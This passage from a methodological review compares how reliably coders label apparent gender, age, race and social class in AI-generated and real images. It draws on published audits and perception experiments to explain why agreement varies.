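The same ordering appears in at least one study of film. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* (Gehman, Guglielmo and Schwebel, 2021) coded heroes and villains in popular American children's films from seven decades. To test reliability, two coders independently labelled 41 characters from seven films. Kappa was 1.00 for gender and for race, 0.75 for socioeconomic status and 0.74 for age.

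These coders had much more to go on than a photograph. They recorded each character's intended portrayal, and a film's plot can show who is a king and who is a servant. The kappa of 0.75 for class is therefore a poor guide to how well coders would agree on still images. Even perfect agreement on 41 characters is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 7%.

Mejia, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *People Like Us*, analysed 223 images that ran with American news stories about food assistance. Their coders recorded whether the people shown presented as white or as people of colour. They coded a sample, discussed their differences and repeated this with new samples until Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.8 for every variable they coded. Practised coders using two categories can evidently reach an acceptable alpha for race in news photographs, but 0.8 is only the minimum they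 had to reach, and the article gives no separate figure for race.

### The coefficients side by side

The table is ordered by the race coefficient where there is one. Numbers in parentheses show how many categories were available, not counting "unsure" or "undetermined". The film study defines its categories in a supplement. All the coefficients are kappas except the alpha for news images.

| Study | Material | Coders | Gender | Age | Race | Other traits |
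|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | People cropped from web photographs | 3 per person | 0.89 (2) | 0.44 (5) | 0.41 (8) | Skin tone 0.24 (6), 0.59 (2) |
| Gisselbaek and colleagues | 1,200 generated hospital leaders | 2 | 0.998 (3) | 0.605 (2) | 0.670 (6) | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,000 generated ophthalmologists | 2 | 1.0 (2) | 0.66 (2) | 0.88 (4) | Glasses 0.98 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 1,000 search-engine images of ophthalmologists | 2 | 0.99 (2) | 0.81 (2) | 0.88 (4) | Glasses 0.98 |
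| Wiegand and colleagues | 9,060 generated patients | 2 per image, from 12 | 0.963 (2) | 0.792 (3) | 0.896 (6) | Weight 0.842 (3) |
| Taati and colleagues | Generated faces of requested races | 2 | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (2) | 0.92 (5) | Expression 0.94 |
| Gehman and colleagues | 41 characters in children's films | 2 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | Socioeconomic status 0.75 |
| Mejia and colleagues | News images about food assistance | Not stated | – | At least 0.8 | At least 0.8 (2) | – |
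| Choi and colleagues | 1,800 generated critical care physicians | 2 | – | – | – | Sex and race together, 0.44–0.87 |
| Sora 2 depression study | 100 generated videos | 2 | – | – | – | Some demographic fields failed the study's own agreement test |

Agreement on gender is the highest or close to it in every row that reports it. Agreement is higher on race than on age in five of the seven rows with separate coefficients for both. The exceptions are PHASE, where the two are nearly equal, and SynPain, where both coders got every age right.

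### Why coefficients for race differ so much

None of these studies varied one condition at a time, so any explanation of the differences is partly a guess, but some explanations fit the table better than others.

Whether the people are real doesn't seem to matter much, since the ophthalmologist coders did equally well on race with generated and search-engine images. How clearly the picture shows a face probably matters more. The crops that Garcia and colleagues used came from assorted web photographs and could be as small as about 70 pixels square, whereas most of the generated images are portraits.

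Agreement also depends on the number of categories. Garcia and colleagues listed East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian separately, while Gandhi and colleagues had a single "Asian" category. If one coder saw a person as East Asian and another saw the same person as Southeast Asian, they would disagree under the first codebook but agree under the second.

But the number of categories can't fully explain the differences in agreement. The audits of hospital leaders and of patients both offered six racial categories, yet their kappas were 0.670 and 0.896, respectively.

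Age labels show more clearly why agreement varies, because three research teams used only two brackets. Kappa was 0.605 when the border was at 40, and 0.66 or 0.81 when it was at 50. It was 1.00 for Taati and colleagues, whose generated people were all aged either 20–35 or 75–93. Coders disagree mainly about people near a border, so kappa depends heavily on how many such people the collection contains.

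The same goes for race. SynPain has no Latino category and counts Spanish people as White in its prompts. Gandhi and colleagues included a Latino category, but coders put only 9 of the generated doctors and 6 of those from search engines in it. Their agreement score of 0.88 therefore measures almost entirely how well coders separate White, Asian and Black doctors.

The 0.92 agreement in SynPain is probably also due in part to prompts that named a group, so agreement may be lower in audits whose prompts don't specify race.

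How mixed the collection is also affects kappa through chance agreement. In PHASE, White people made up 62.5% of the total. From the shares of unanimous and two-to-one votes, any two coders agreed on ethnicity about 64% of the time, and kappa was 0.41. If all eight groups had been equally common and coders had still agreed 64% of the time, kappa would have been 0.59. (They might well have agreed less often, if White faces were the easy ones.)

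Training is a plausible reason for the gap in agreement between the patient and hospital-leader audits. Both teams used the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits, as their reference for race, but the twelve coders in the patient audit also labelled a practice set and discussed it as a group before they began. Gisselbaek and colleagues suggest that future studies could try coder training and structured group discussion. However, the coders who labelled the ophthalmologists relied on their "best judgement" and still reached agreement of 0.88.

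Garcia and colleagues suspect that their coders' shared background inflated even the 0.41 agreement they found. Of the 84 workers who completed their survey, 73.8% were from the United States, and only 14.3% reported having one of the three darker skin tones. If people who grew up in one country learn similar racial categories, their agreement may be a poor guide to how other viewers would label the same faces. In the patient audit, coders of nine nationalities still reached a kappa of 0.896, but they had practised together and may have learned a shared convention.

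### What happens to the unclear cases

Researchers can raise an agreement coefficient substantially by choosing which images coders see. Gandhi and colleagues replaced any image with an unclear subject or indistinct features. Wiegand and colleagues excluded images that cut off the eyes, nose or mouth, or made it unclear whom to code. Both choices are sensible for a study of portraits, but they remove some of the hardest images to code before anyone measures agreement.

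An "unsure" option can lower an agreement coefficient if researchers count it as a category. In the audit of hospital leaders, coders could choose "multiracial" or "undetermined", which gave them two more ways to disagree about an ambiguous face. This may partly explain why kappa for race was lower in that audit than in the patient audit, which had neither option.

The film researchers handled unclear cases well when they scored characters' moral values. They first measured how well the two coders agreed on whether a film gave enough information to assign a score, and got a kappa of 0.84. They then measured agreement on the scores themselves and got an intraclass correlation (a reliability measure for numerical ratings) of 0.87. The second figure alone would have described only two thirds of the judgements, because it left out the 33.2% of cases in which at least one coder declined to score.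 The same two-step test would suit apparent race or class.

### How researchers report agreement

Some published averages hide low agreement on one variable. Gandhi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.92 for generated images of ophthalmologists, but four of the seven variables are glasses, stethoscopes, scrubs and white coats. The average for gender, age and race alone is 0.85, and the kappa for age is 0.66. Their paper lists every coefficient in a table.

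*Parasocial interactions with media characters*, a study of film and television characters chosen by viewers, reports an average alpha of 0.99 across its sociodemographic items, with more detail in an online supplement. The test used ten randomly selected cases, which is too few to show much about any category that is even slightly uncommon. The high average probably reflects items that were obvious from the plot.

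*Gender-Role Portrayals in Television Advertising Across the Globe* reports that 65% of its reliability measures were above an alpha of 0.80. The measures came from three tests of ten advertisements each, in which 30 coders took part, and the variables included the main character's age. The percentage alone doesn't show whether age was among the roughly one-third of measures that were not above 0.80.

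Researchers need to calculate agreement from the coders' first, independent labels, as Wiegand and colleagues did before bringing in a third coder. For *Gender representations and portrayal of adults in children's television advertising*, three coders labelled 189 Indian advertisements and then reviewed their differences until they agreed. There were 62 discrepancies, 32 of them about the type of reward shown or the argument for the product. Discussing disagreements is a good way to settle the final labels, but an agreement coefficient calculated afterwards would be 1 however much the coders had disagreed at first.

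Mejia and colleagues' repeated rounds fall somewhere in between. Each round used new photographs, so the coders had not already agreed on how to label them. But the team stopped at the first round in which every variable passed, and that result may have been partly luck. Publishing the alpha from every round would let readers judge how much the coders improved.

How well an agreement score describes a study's data also depends on whose labels the researchers analysed. In the film study, one of the two coders labelled the remaining characters alone after the reliability test. The researchers analysed her labels, so the kappas of 0.74 and 0.75 describe the data they used. In the hospital-leader audit, two people coded every image and settled each disagreement by consensus. The final labels are probably somewhat more reliable than the 0.670 between individual coders suggests, although consensus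 can also mean that the more confident coder wins.

The verbal grades for agreement are also hard to compare between articles. Choi and colleagues call a kappa of 0.44 "weak", and Garcia and colleagues call the same value "moderate", because they use different published scales.

Published studies may also leave out variables that coders disagreed on. Gehman and colleagues dropped motivation, courage and trustworthiness because kappa was below 0.50 for each, and they name all three in the article. If other researchers drop their worst variables without mentioning it, published coefficients will overstate how well coders agree, particularly on traits like apparent class that are easy to leave out of a paper about gender and race.

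## Why do observers disagree about apparent race?

Psychologists and sociologists have run more direct tests of why people disagree about race than the published audits can, often by changing one thing at a time. Their participants, usually called observers, are mostly students or online volunteers with little or no training. These observers probably disagree more than a practised pair of coders would, but the same influences can affect coders too.

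### Faces that fit more than one category

Some faces produce far more disagreement than others. Feliciano had 29 undergraduates code the photographs of 4,676 online daters, with at least seven coders per dater. They could choose White, Black, Latino, Asian, "other" or "don't know".

The table shows the average share of coders who chose each label, grouped by how the daters identified themselves. "Other" includes Asian and multiracial answers. The last column estimates how often two randomly chosen coders would agree. For example, if 80% of coders see a face as Latino and 20% see it as White, two of them agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The estimates apply this rule to the average shares and their spread across daters, and correct for having only about seven coders per dater.

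| Dater's self-identification | Daters | White | Black | Latino | Other | Two coders agree (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,336 | 0% | 97% | 2% | 1% | 96% |
| White | 1,458 | 92% | 0% | 6% | 1% | 89% |
| Latino | 1,158 | 11% | 5% | 80% | 3% | 77% |
| Black and Latino | 102 | 0% | 77% | 18% | 5% | 74% |
| Black and White | 42 | 14% | 67% | 15% | 4% | 65% |
| Latino and White | 213 | 36% | 2% | 58% | 5% | 61% |

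The same coders, following the same instructions, would therefore look very reliable on one set of photographs and rather unreliable on another. Coders could also write in a multiracial answer under "other", but they rarely did. For daters who identified as both Black and White, only 4% of the answers fell under "other".

Coders split most often when a person's features suggested different races. Feliciano estimated that for 74% of daters with light skin, full lips and braided or tightly curled hair, fewer than 60% of coders would agree on any one of White, Black or Latino. That figure is rough because few daters had braided or tightly curled hair. For daters with dark skin, thin lips and straight hair, most coders would choose Black in about half of cases and Latino in 28%, with no clear majority in the rest.

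Multiracial people are the clearest example of people whose faces fit several categories. *Do You See What I Am?* (Herman, 2010) found that observers saw close to half of multiracial adolescents as belonging to a single race. Adolescents who identified as Black were nearly always seen as Black, but not always as multiracial.

A "multiracial" option in the codebook doesn't solve this, because people use it less readily than the older categories. Chen and Hamilton (2012), in *Natural ambiguities*, showed 134 students twelve faces and asked them to press a key for Black, White or Multiracial as quickly as possible for each one. Four of the faces were software blends of a Black and a White face in equal parts. Students chose "Multiracial" for 58% of the blends, "Black" for 79% of the Black faces and "White" for 92% of the White ones. When they chose the expected label, they took about 1.3 seconds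 for a blend and 0.9 seconds for the other faces.

The result held in a second experiment with photographs of people who had one Black and one White parent (62% "Multiracial"), and in a third with Asian–White faces (49%). An analysis of the images found that the Black–White faces varied less among themselves than either the Black or the White faces did, so greater variety does not explain the result for those faces. Time pressure and a distracting second task made students worse at recognising multiracial faces but did not affect their labels for the others. Chen and Hamilton conclude that the multiracial category is newer and less practised, so using it takes deliberate effort.

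Coders of images usually have no time limit, which should help them recognize multiracial faces. In an earlier experiment that Chen and Hamilton describe, observers with unlimited time chose "Multiracial" for 79% of the morphs. But observers may use the category much less when they have more alternatives. Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, photographed 88 people of mixed ancestry and had 499 online participants label ten faces each. The options were Asian, Black, Latino, White, "biracial or multiracial" and other. On average, only 10% of the labels for a face were "biracial or multiracial". Latino was the most common label, at 26%, followed by Black and Asian at 21% each and White at 19%.

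The averages and their spread across faces imply that two of these observers would agree only about 45% of the time. Poor pictures can't be the reason, since everyone sat at the same distance from the camera, under studio lighting, in the same grey T-shirt. The much lower use of "multiracial" than in the laboratory experiments is probably due in part to the other options. A student who can choose only Black, White or Multiracial has one obvious place to put a face that looks in between, whereas these participants could also choose Latino or Asian. (Most of the 88 people reported some Asian and European ancestry, so the faces differed too.)

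### Who is looking

For a long time, researchers explained how Americans label racially mixed faces as hypodescent, the tendency to assign people of mixed descent to the group with lower status. The "one-drop rule" of slavery and segregation, for example, counted anyone with any known African ancestry as Black. In a 2008 experiment by Destiny Peery and Galen Bodenhausen, observers in Illinois made quick judgements of Black–White morphs, calling them Black 57.5% of the time and White 41.5% of the time. The gap widened when the observers learned about the person's background.

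*Arguing that Black is White* (Lewis, 2016) points out that nearly all the observers in such experiments were not Black and lived in mostly White places, so they may have been noticing whatever looked unusual to them rather than whatever had lower status. To separate the two explanations, Lewis recruited 19 White British students and 18 Black students who had arrived from African countries within the previous six months. In both groups, fewer than 10% of the people the students knew were of the other race.

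Both groups of observers judged the same 300 profile pictures, 100 each from Facebook groups for White, Black and mixed-race people. They judged each picture twice, once on whether the person would describe themselves as White and once on whether they would describe themselves as Black. The two groups agreed closely on the White and Black faces, giving the expected answer for at least 92% of them, but their answers leaned in opposite directions on the mixed-race faces.

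| Answer for the 100 mixed-race faces | White British observers | Black African observers |
|---|---|---|
| Black but not White | 60% | 14% |
| White but not Black | 14% | 50% |
| Both | 7% | 9% |
| Neither | 14% | 24% |

Hypodescent predicts that both groups would mostly answer "Black", so this result is strong evidence against it as a universal rule. The result fits the idea that people notice the part of a face that is less familiar to them, but Lewis acknowledges that his design can't separate familiarity from other differences between the groups, such as how salient or powerful each race seems to them. He also cites a New Zealand experiment in which people of Chinese heritage were more likely than people of European heritage to classify Chinese–European blends as European.

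The available labels also matter. When Chen and Hamilton added a "Multiracial" key, students labelled morphs White in 33% of their answers and Black in 9%. For photographs of real people with one Black and one White parent, answers did not reliably favour either White or Black. Hypodescent may therefore occur mainly when observers have to choose between two categories.

Herman, however, reports that observers' own demographic characteristics and exposure to other races did not affect how often their labels matched the adolescents' self-identification. This conflicts less with Lewis's findings than it seems to, because two groups of observers can match self-identification equally often while making opposite errors. Herman's American observers had also grown up with much the same racial categories, whereas Lewis's two groups came from different continents.

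Feliciano looked for differences between observers on a single American campus. The share of daters that coders labelled Black did not depend on the coders' race. Coders also neither favoured nor avoided their own group, although an earlier study she reviews found that White, Asian and multiracial observers were more likely to place ambiguous faces in their own group. Black coders were less likely than others to choose White, and coders disagreed more often about photographs that had more Black coders. But only two of the 29 coders were Black, so these patterns may reflect the habits of two people.

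Her largest observer effect was for the coder's gender. According to her model, an all-male group of coders would have a 0.18 probability of seeing a given dater as White and a 0.45 probability of seeing the same dater as Latino, compared with 0.34 and 0.20 for an all-female group. The direction of the effect may well be right, but its size is uncertain because the all-male figures extend the model far beyond the data. Five of the coders were men, and women made up 83% of the coders for the average photograph.

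### What surrounds the face

Observers also take cues about race from things other than the face, such as clothing. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) morphed each of 16 computer-generated faces from White to Black in 13 steps and showed them with either a business suit or a janitor's uniform. Thirty-four students labelled every face as Black or White as quickly and accurately as they could. Each student saw half of the faces in suits and half in uniforms, and the researchers switched the clothing between students, so differences between the faces could not explain any effect of clothing.

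Students were more likely to label a face Black when it was shown with a janitor's uniform and White when it was shown with a suit. The effect was modest, though larger for more ambiguous faces. Students labelled the face at the exact midpoint between Black and White as Black about 60–70% of the time, and the coefficients from this experiment and a second one imply that changing the clothes moved that figure by roughly four to six percentage points.

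In the second experiment, 21 students answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to a "White" or "Black" button in one of the upper corners. When students labelled a face in a janitor's uniform White, the path of the mouse still bent slightly towards "Black", and when they labelled a face in a suit Black, it bent towards "White". Freeman and colleagues take this as a sign that the clothing brought the other category to mind before the student settled on an answer. They caution that the clothes may have had this effect through stereotypes about intelligence, pay or "dirty work" rather than through status itself. The students also had only two labels to choose from and had to answer quickly.

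Official records may show the same kind of influence. *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics* (Edgar, Daneshvari and colleagues, 2011) describes research that compared the race recorded by medical examiners with the race given by the next of kin. A death from cirrhosis raised the odds of a Native American label 2.9 times, and a death by homicide raised the odds of an African American label 2.4 times. The research was not an experiment, but it examined real decisions that professionals made without a time limit.

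In image studies, cues such as clothing and surroundings push every coder in the same direction. If a white coat makes an ambiguous face look slightly more White to both coders, they will still agree, and kappa will not reveal the bias. Cropping the surroundings out of a photograph, as the PHASE researchers did, removes the room but leaves some of the clothing. This is a particular problem for studies of apparent class, because a coder who sees poverty in a picture may be a little more likely to see the person as Black, and the two labels will then be related partly because of the coder.

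### Categories with more neighbours

In American studies, labels such as Latino, Native American, Middle Eastern and South Asian are less stable than Black and White, even when observers have much more information than a photograph provides.

Edgar and colleagues had eight untrained observers review the records of 1,919 orthodontic patients from Albuquerque, New Mexico, with at least two observers for each patient. Observers of the same patient saw the same facial photographs, name and address, and could choose as many races as they liked. For 1,521 patients, both observers chose only one race.

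Among those patients, when one observer chose African American, the other did so 96% of the time. The figure was 94% for European American but only 75% for Native American. Kappa was 0.98 for African American, 0.92 for European American, 0.89 for Asian, 0.87 for Hispanic and 0.85 for Native American. When one observer chose Native American, the other chose Hispanic 21% of the time, and when one chose Hispanic, the other chose European American 12% of the time. Edgar and colleagues link this confusion to history, since Hispanic New Mexicans descend almost entirely from Native American and European ancestors.

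These figures are high for race, partly because of two features of the study. First, it left out patients for whom an observer chose more than one race, which removed many of the ambiguous cases. Overall agreement on those patients was just 66%. Second, the observers knew the patients' names. When they recorded which cues had informed their judgement, they agreed most consistently on the name for Asian and Hispanic patients. Coders who have only a picture lack this cue, which is the best one for the groups that are hardest to label.

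Skin colour was much less useful than one might expect. Observers agreed that it was informative mainly when they also agreed that the patient was European American. Edgar and colleagues suggest that in a city as mixed as Albuquerque, light skin marks one group while a range of darker shades can belong to any of the others. (Seven of the eight observers identified as European American and the eighth as African American and European American, so other residents might divide people up differently.)

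Marquet, Hipp and colleagues (2019), in *Use of SOPARC to assess physical activity in parks*, tested live observation, which is closer to coding video. Pairs of observers stood in 20 New York City parks and independently counted the people in each area by sex, age group, race and level of activity, 4,725 times in all. The observers had nine hours of training. In areas with at least one person, the two arrived at the same number of Asian visitors 71% of the time, of African American visitors 58% of the time and of Latino visitors 48% of the time. (If either observer counted 11 or more people, a difference of up to 10% still passed as agreement.)

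Even these figures include areas where both observers counted nobody from the group, which raises agreement. In areas where at least one observer counted an Asian visitor, for instance, agreement on the number of Asians was 47%, compared with 71% across all areas. The comparison between groups is also not entirely fair, because the parks in Asian neighbourhoods were more homogeneous, while Latino and African American visitors often used the same parks.

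In discussion, the observers said they had trouble telling Latino visitors from White, South Asian and African American ones. When they were unsure about an Asian visitor, the alternative was usually White, and for an African American visitor it was usually Latino. Because Latino was easily confused with three other categories, observers had more ways to disagree about it. The instructions to use "other" when in doubt added another source of disagreement, since one observer might be unsure about a person whom the second confidently labelled Latino. Marquet and colleagues suspect that park studies using this method mainly capture Latinos with darker skin, whom observers recognise more easily.

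In experiments that Ma and colleagues review, observers labelled faces morphed about halfway between a Black face and a White face as Hispanic more often than as either Black or White, although neither original face was Hispanic. When observers could write their own labels, they often wrote "Hispanic" or "Middle Eastern". Herman found that observers' labels matched self-identification less often for adolescents with Asian, Hispanic, American Indian or Middle Eastern backgrounds than for those who identified as Black or White.

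Observers also disagree when a codebook has no obvious category for a group. Feliciano listed neither Middle Eastern nor Indian, so coders who thought a dater was one or the other had to write it in under "other". A coder who thought a dater was Indian could as reasonably have ticked "Asian". Two coders could therefore agree that a dater looked Indian and still record different labels, which a sentence in the codebook saying which label to use would have prevented.

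### The same observer, asked twice

The same person can also label the same face differently on different occasions. For *Capturing variability in children's faces* (2025), Thierry, Uddenberg and colleagues generated 500 artificial photographs of children and had 585 American adults judge the children's age, gender, race and emotional expression. Each participant saw 25 faces, five of them twice, and had 15 options for race as well as a space to write in another.

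| Judgement | Same participant, second time | Different participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Kappa 0.92 | 90% agreement |
| Emotion | Kappa 0.72 | 74% agreement |
| Race or ethnicity | Kappa 0.58 | 47% agreement |
| Age | Intraclass correlation 0.94 | Intraclass correlation 0.53 |

The two columns use different measures for the first three rows, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the race figures can be roughly converted. White was the most common label for 39% of the faces, Latino for 16% and Black for 15%, with the rest spread over many small categories. If individual labels were spread in a similar way, chance agreement would be about 0.2, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean that participants gave the same answer twice for about two faces in three. Participants saw the faces again within the same 15-minute session, so some probably remembered their first answers, and a longer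 gap might have lowered agreement.

These faces were unusually hard to label because they were artificial children's faces chosen for diversity, and the list separated groups that many codebooks merge, such as Chinese and Filipino. We can't use a kappa of 0.58 to predict how consistent a trained coder would be with four categories, but it does show that one label from one person can be partly a matter of chance.

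If such random slips were the only source of disagreement, two people would agree about as often as one person agrees with themselves. For race, two people agreed 47% of the time, while one person gave the same answer twice roughly 65% of the time. This gap suggests that participants also had lasting differences in how they saw or named the faces. The contrast is starker for age, where participants gave almost the same age the second time but differed considerably from one another, as they would if some consistently guessed older than others.

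Adding coders averages out random errors but not tendencies the coders share. If five coders label a face independently, and each has an 80% chance of choosing the label most viewers would choose, the majority will choose it 94% of the time. In Lewis's experiment, however, White British observers were more likely to choose Black than White for 76 of the 100 mixed-race faces, and Black African observers for only 10. By majority vote, a large panel from the first group would label about three quarters of those faces Black, and a large panel from the second about a tenth. Adding coders would make each panel's majority more stable but would not bring the two panels closer together.

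Coders on the same team can also differ systematically, and the usual checks may miss it. Edgar and colleagues tested whether any of their observers chose races differently from the others and found no sign of a difference (P = 1.00), but their test appears unable to detect one. It seems to have compared each observer's average share across the five races, which is always 20% because each observer's shares add up to 100%. One observer labelled 91% of patients European American and 5% Hispanic, while another labelled 45% as each. These observers may have labelled different patients, so the figures don't prove that they saw the same people differently.

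Researchers can separate the two sources with a little extra work. They can measure slips by having each coder relabel some images after a few weeks. They can find lasting differences between coders by assigning images at random and comparing how often each coder uses each label, because coders with similar images should use each label about equally often. Neither check detects an influence that shifts every coder's labels the same way, such as a janitor's uniform. To detect the effect of clothing, researchers would have to show different coders the same face in different clothes.

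## Why do coders agree on gender but not on social class?

A coder who labels gender presentation can use hair, facial hair, build, clothing and the shape of the face. For most people these cues all suggest the same gender, so if a hat hides the hair, the coder can still rely on the rest. Codebooks usually offer two main categories, which coders learned to tell apart as small children. Few people look close to the border between them, so small differences in where coders draw it rarely change the label.

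Apparent class has fewer cues than gender, and they often conflict. A well-groomed man in a bare room could be poor, or he could be a rich man who is moving house. The categories also divide a continuous scale, with no clear point where "low" ends and "middle" begins. Scholars themselves define class differently. *Social judgments at the intersection of class and gender across cultures* describes one tradition that defines it by who owns and controls productive assets, and another that treats it as a culture people learn from their surroundings. The Sora 2 depression study gave its coders a list of cues for class, but their kappa was still only 0.20.

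### What near-perfect agreement on gender leaves out

The gender coefficients close to 1 come mostly from portraits of one person, but ordinary photographs also contain people who are distant, facing away or cut off by the frame. In *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness*, Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) had coders relabel 100,000 images from OpenImages, the photograph collection in which earlier coders had labelled many tiny figures male. The new labels are known as MIAP (More Inclusive Annotations for People).

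The coders drew a box around every person and labelled each one "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown". Their instructions were to consider the person's whole appearance, since a man may wear jewellery and a woman may have short hair. They were to choose "unknown" when the image gave too little information, but they could choose either of the other labels even if the face was hidden.

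The coders marked 454,331 people and labelled 174,047 masculine, 100,672 feminine and 179,612 (40%) unknown. Schumann and colleagues don't report how often coders agreed. Measuring agreement without the unknown cases would test the coders only on the 60% of people whose gender presentation someone had already found clear enough to label.

Dropping these cases can also change a study's results. Among people with a gender label, 63% look masculine. The masculine share of everyone would be 38% if all the unknown people had looked feminine and 78% if they had all looked masculine. The unknown group is almost certainly a mixture, so the real uncertainty is smaller, but the 63% describes only the people coders could classify.

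To see how dropping unclear cases affects kappa, suppose two coders label 100 figures in street photographs. Both write "man" for 40, "woman" for 24 and "unclear" for 26. For the other ten, one coder writes "unclear" and the other writes "man" (six figures) or "woman" (four). Each coder is the unsure one for five of the ten.

Kappa for gender presentation is 1.00 if the researchers drop every figure that either coder called unclear, which leaves 64 of the 100 figures. It is 0.85 if they keep "unclear" as a category, and 0.77 on the simpler question of whether the figure's gender presentation is visible at all. A paper that reports only the 1.00 should also state how many figures it covers.

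Children can also drop out. The coders gave gender labels to people they had marked as "young", but Schumann and colleagues changed all of these labels to "unknown" in the published data to keep anyone from using them to build gender classifiers. This affects up to 28,806 people and could bring the unknown share to 46%. Children are probably harder to label too, because their faces and builds differ less by sex. In the study by Thierry and colleagues, participants who labelled artificial faces of children agreed on gender less often than the coders of generated hospital leaders did. But those participants were also untrained, so the children's age may not explain the whole gap.

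Some people are left out before coders can label them. The original OpenImages labels for people were "man", "woman", "boy", "girl" and "person". Software proposed labels for each picture, and coders confirmed or rejected them. In the training images, other coders then drew boxes only for the most specific confirmed labels. One photograph had the confirmed labels "person", "woman" and "suit". Because "woman" is more specific than "person", nobody drew boxes for "person", and the men in suits were left out. A person who looked like none of the four gendered labels could also be left out.

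When the MIAP coders marked everyone, they found people without boxes in 30% of the images. Their labels raised the number of feminine-looking people by 32% and masculine-looking people by 21%. Schumann and colleagues suspect that wording contributed to the gap, because English speakers often call an adult woman a girl but seldom call an adult man a boy. An agreement coefficient could not have revealed these omissions, because it is calculated only from the people whom coders labelled.

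Agreement between coders also doesn't show whether a person's identity matches their presentation. Two coders may both label a nonbinary person "predominantly masculine", and this becomes an error only when a researcher reports the person as a man. Schumann and colleagues left "nonbinary" out of their codebook. They cite guidelines by Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues, under which researchers should use gender identity only where people can report it themselves.

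### How much of someone's class can strangers see?

In *The Visibility of Social Class From Facial Cues*, Bjornsdottir and Rule (2017) tested whether people can tell rich from poor by looking at faces. They collected 160 photographs of White Americans aged 18–35 from dating advertisements. Half of the people pictured reported incomes above $150,000 and half below $35,000. The researchers cropped each photograph to the face, removed the colour and asked 81 Canadian students to sort the faces into rich and poor. Eighty American online workers then repeated the task.

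The researchers scored each observer with A′, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The students averaged 0.61 and the online workers 0.64. For an observer who uses both labels equally often, these scores correspond to getting about 56% and 58% of the faces right. Because they are averages of individual scores, they describe a typical observer's accuracy, not the accuracy of a panel's pooled judgments.

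The observers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would by chance. On average, 50% of observers called a given face rich, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across faces. Two observers would therefore agree on about 57% of the faces (0.5 + 2 × 0.19²), a kappa of roughly 0.14. This was a fairly easy version of the task, since it had two categories and included no one with a middle income. Coders choosing among low, middle and high for people of all incomes have to make finer distinctions.

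The limited agreement on social class came largely from a shared stereotype. Faces that other participants rated as attractive, healthy and intelligent were much more likely to be called rich (a correlation of 0.80), but these ratings were only modestly related to actual income (0.36).

Rich people can perhaps afford more flattering dating photographs, so Bjornsdottir and Rule also used standardised portraits of Canadian students with neutral expressions. Half the students had family incomes below $60,000 and half above $100,000. A′ fell to 0.52, barely above guessing, and was 0.50 when the same students smiled. Smiling also made students look richer, whatever their family income. Observers called 37% of the neutral faces rich but 55% of the smiling ones. Sad expressions alone might therefore lead coders to see fewer well-off people in a set of videos about depression.

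Observers judge social class more accurately from bodies than from faces. In *Social Judgments from Faces and Bodies* (Bjornsdottir, Connor and Rule, 2024), observers sorted photographs of people's faces, their bodies or the whole person into rich and poor. Based on the rates in the paper's supplement, a typical observer was right about 53% of the time with a neutral face and 57% with either a body or the whole person.

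The researchers then separated the body's outline from the clothing. Observers were right about 55% of the time when they saw a silhouette, which shows build and posture, but only 52% when they saw only the clothes. This casts some doubt on codebooks that list clothing as a main cue for class. But the people in the photographs wore their own clothes, which may not have differed much, whereas a costume designer or an image generator may dress a character specifically to look poor. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate clothing from body shape and posture.

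Video with sound gives a coder more cues to social class. In *Signs of socioeconomic status* (2009), researchers filmed people of different backgrounds talking with a stranger. Those of higher status showed more signs of disengagement, such as doodling, and observers who watched 60-second clips could judge status better than chance. In *Signs of Social Class*, Kraus, Park and Tan (2017) compared 60 seconds of video, 20 photographs from a person's Facebook profile and recordings of seven isolated words. Observers guessed income better than chance from each and did best with the words, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Strangers Can Detect Social Class in Just Seven Words*.

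Judgments of social class can be only slightly better than chance. In another experiment by Kraus's group, described in Scientific American's *Americans Are Fast to Judge Social Class*, 229 listeners heard 27 speakers and were right 55% of the time about whether a speaker had a college education.

| What observers saw or heard | Judgement | Right answers, typical single observer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
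| Faces from dating photographs | Rich or poor | About 56–58% | Bjornsdottir and Rule |
| Mouths only, same photographs | Rich or poor | About 54% | Bjornsdottir and Rule |
| Eyes only, same photographs | Rich or poor | About 51% | Bjornsdottir and Rule |
| Neutral student portraits | Rich or poor | About 51% | Bjornsdottir and Rule |
| Smiling student portraits | Rich or poor | 50% | Bjornsdottir and Rule |
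| Neutral faces, second set | Rich or poor | About 53% | Bjornsdottir and colleagues |
| Bodies or whole persons | Rich or poor | About 57% | Bjornsdottir and colleagues |
| Recorded speech | College education or not | 55% | Scientific American |

AI-generated figures have no true income for coders to guess, but the experiments suggest that coders will also agree poorly on class unless the picture contains much stronger cues than a face or ordinary clothes.

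### Why a panel looks more reliable than its members

Psychologists often report a more flattering number, the reliability of a whole panel's average rating. They usually measure it with Cronbach's alpha, which is different from Krippendorff's. If k observers rate the same faces and the average correlation between two observers' ratings is r, Cronbach's alpha is about kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so it rises with the number of observers even if any two of them barely agree. Hehman, Sutherland and colleagues (2017), in *The Unique Contributions of Perceiver and Target Characteristics in Person Perception*, warn against reading a high value as evidence that observers agree.

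Bjornsdottir and Rule had about 30 observers rate each trait, aiming for an alpha of 0.80. With 30 observers, an average correlation of only 0.12 between pairs is enough to reach that. When observers rated how educated the students in the neutral portraits looked, alpha was 0.55, which implies an average correlation of about 0.04. Any two observers' guesses were almost unrelated, so the researchers left education, one of the main components of socioeconomic status, out of their analysis.

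When a content analysis uses two coders, its labels come from one or two people, so the relevant figure is how well individuals agree, not a panel's alpha.

### Different cues or different borders

Two coders can disagree about class because they notice or weigh different things, or because they see the same things but draw the lines between low, middle and high at different points. Kappa alone doesn't distinguish between these problems, as an invented example with 100 figures shows.

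| | Coders draw different borders | Coders use different cues |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "low" | 10 | 13 |
| Both write "middle" | 40 | 45 |
| Both write "high" | 20 | 12 |
| B's label is one step higher than A's | 30 | 15 |
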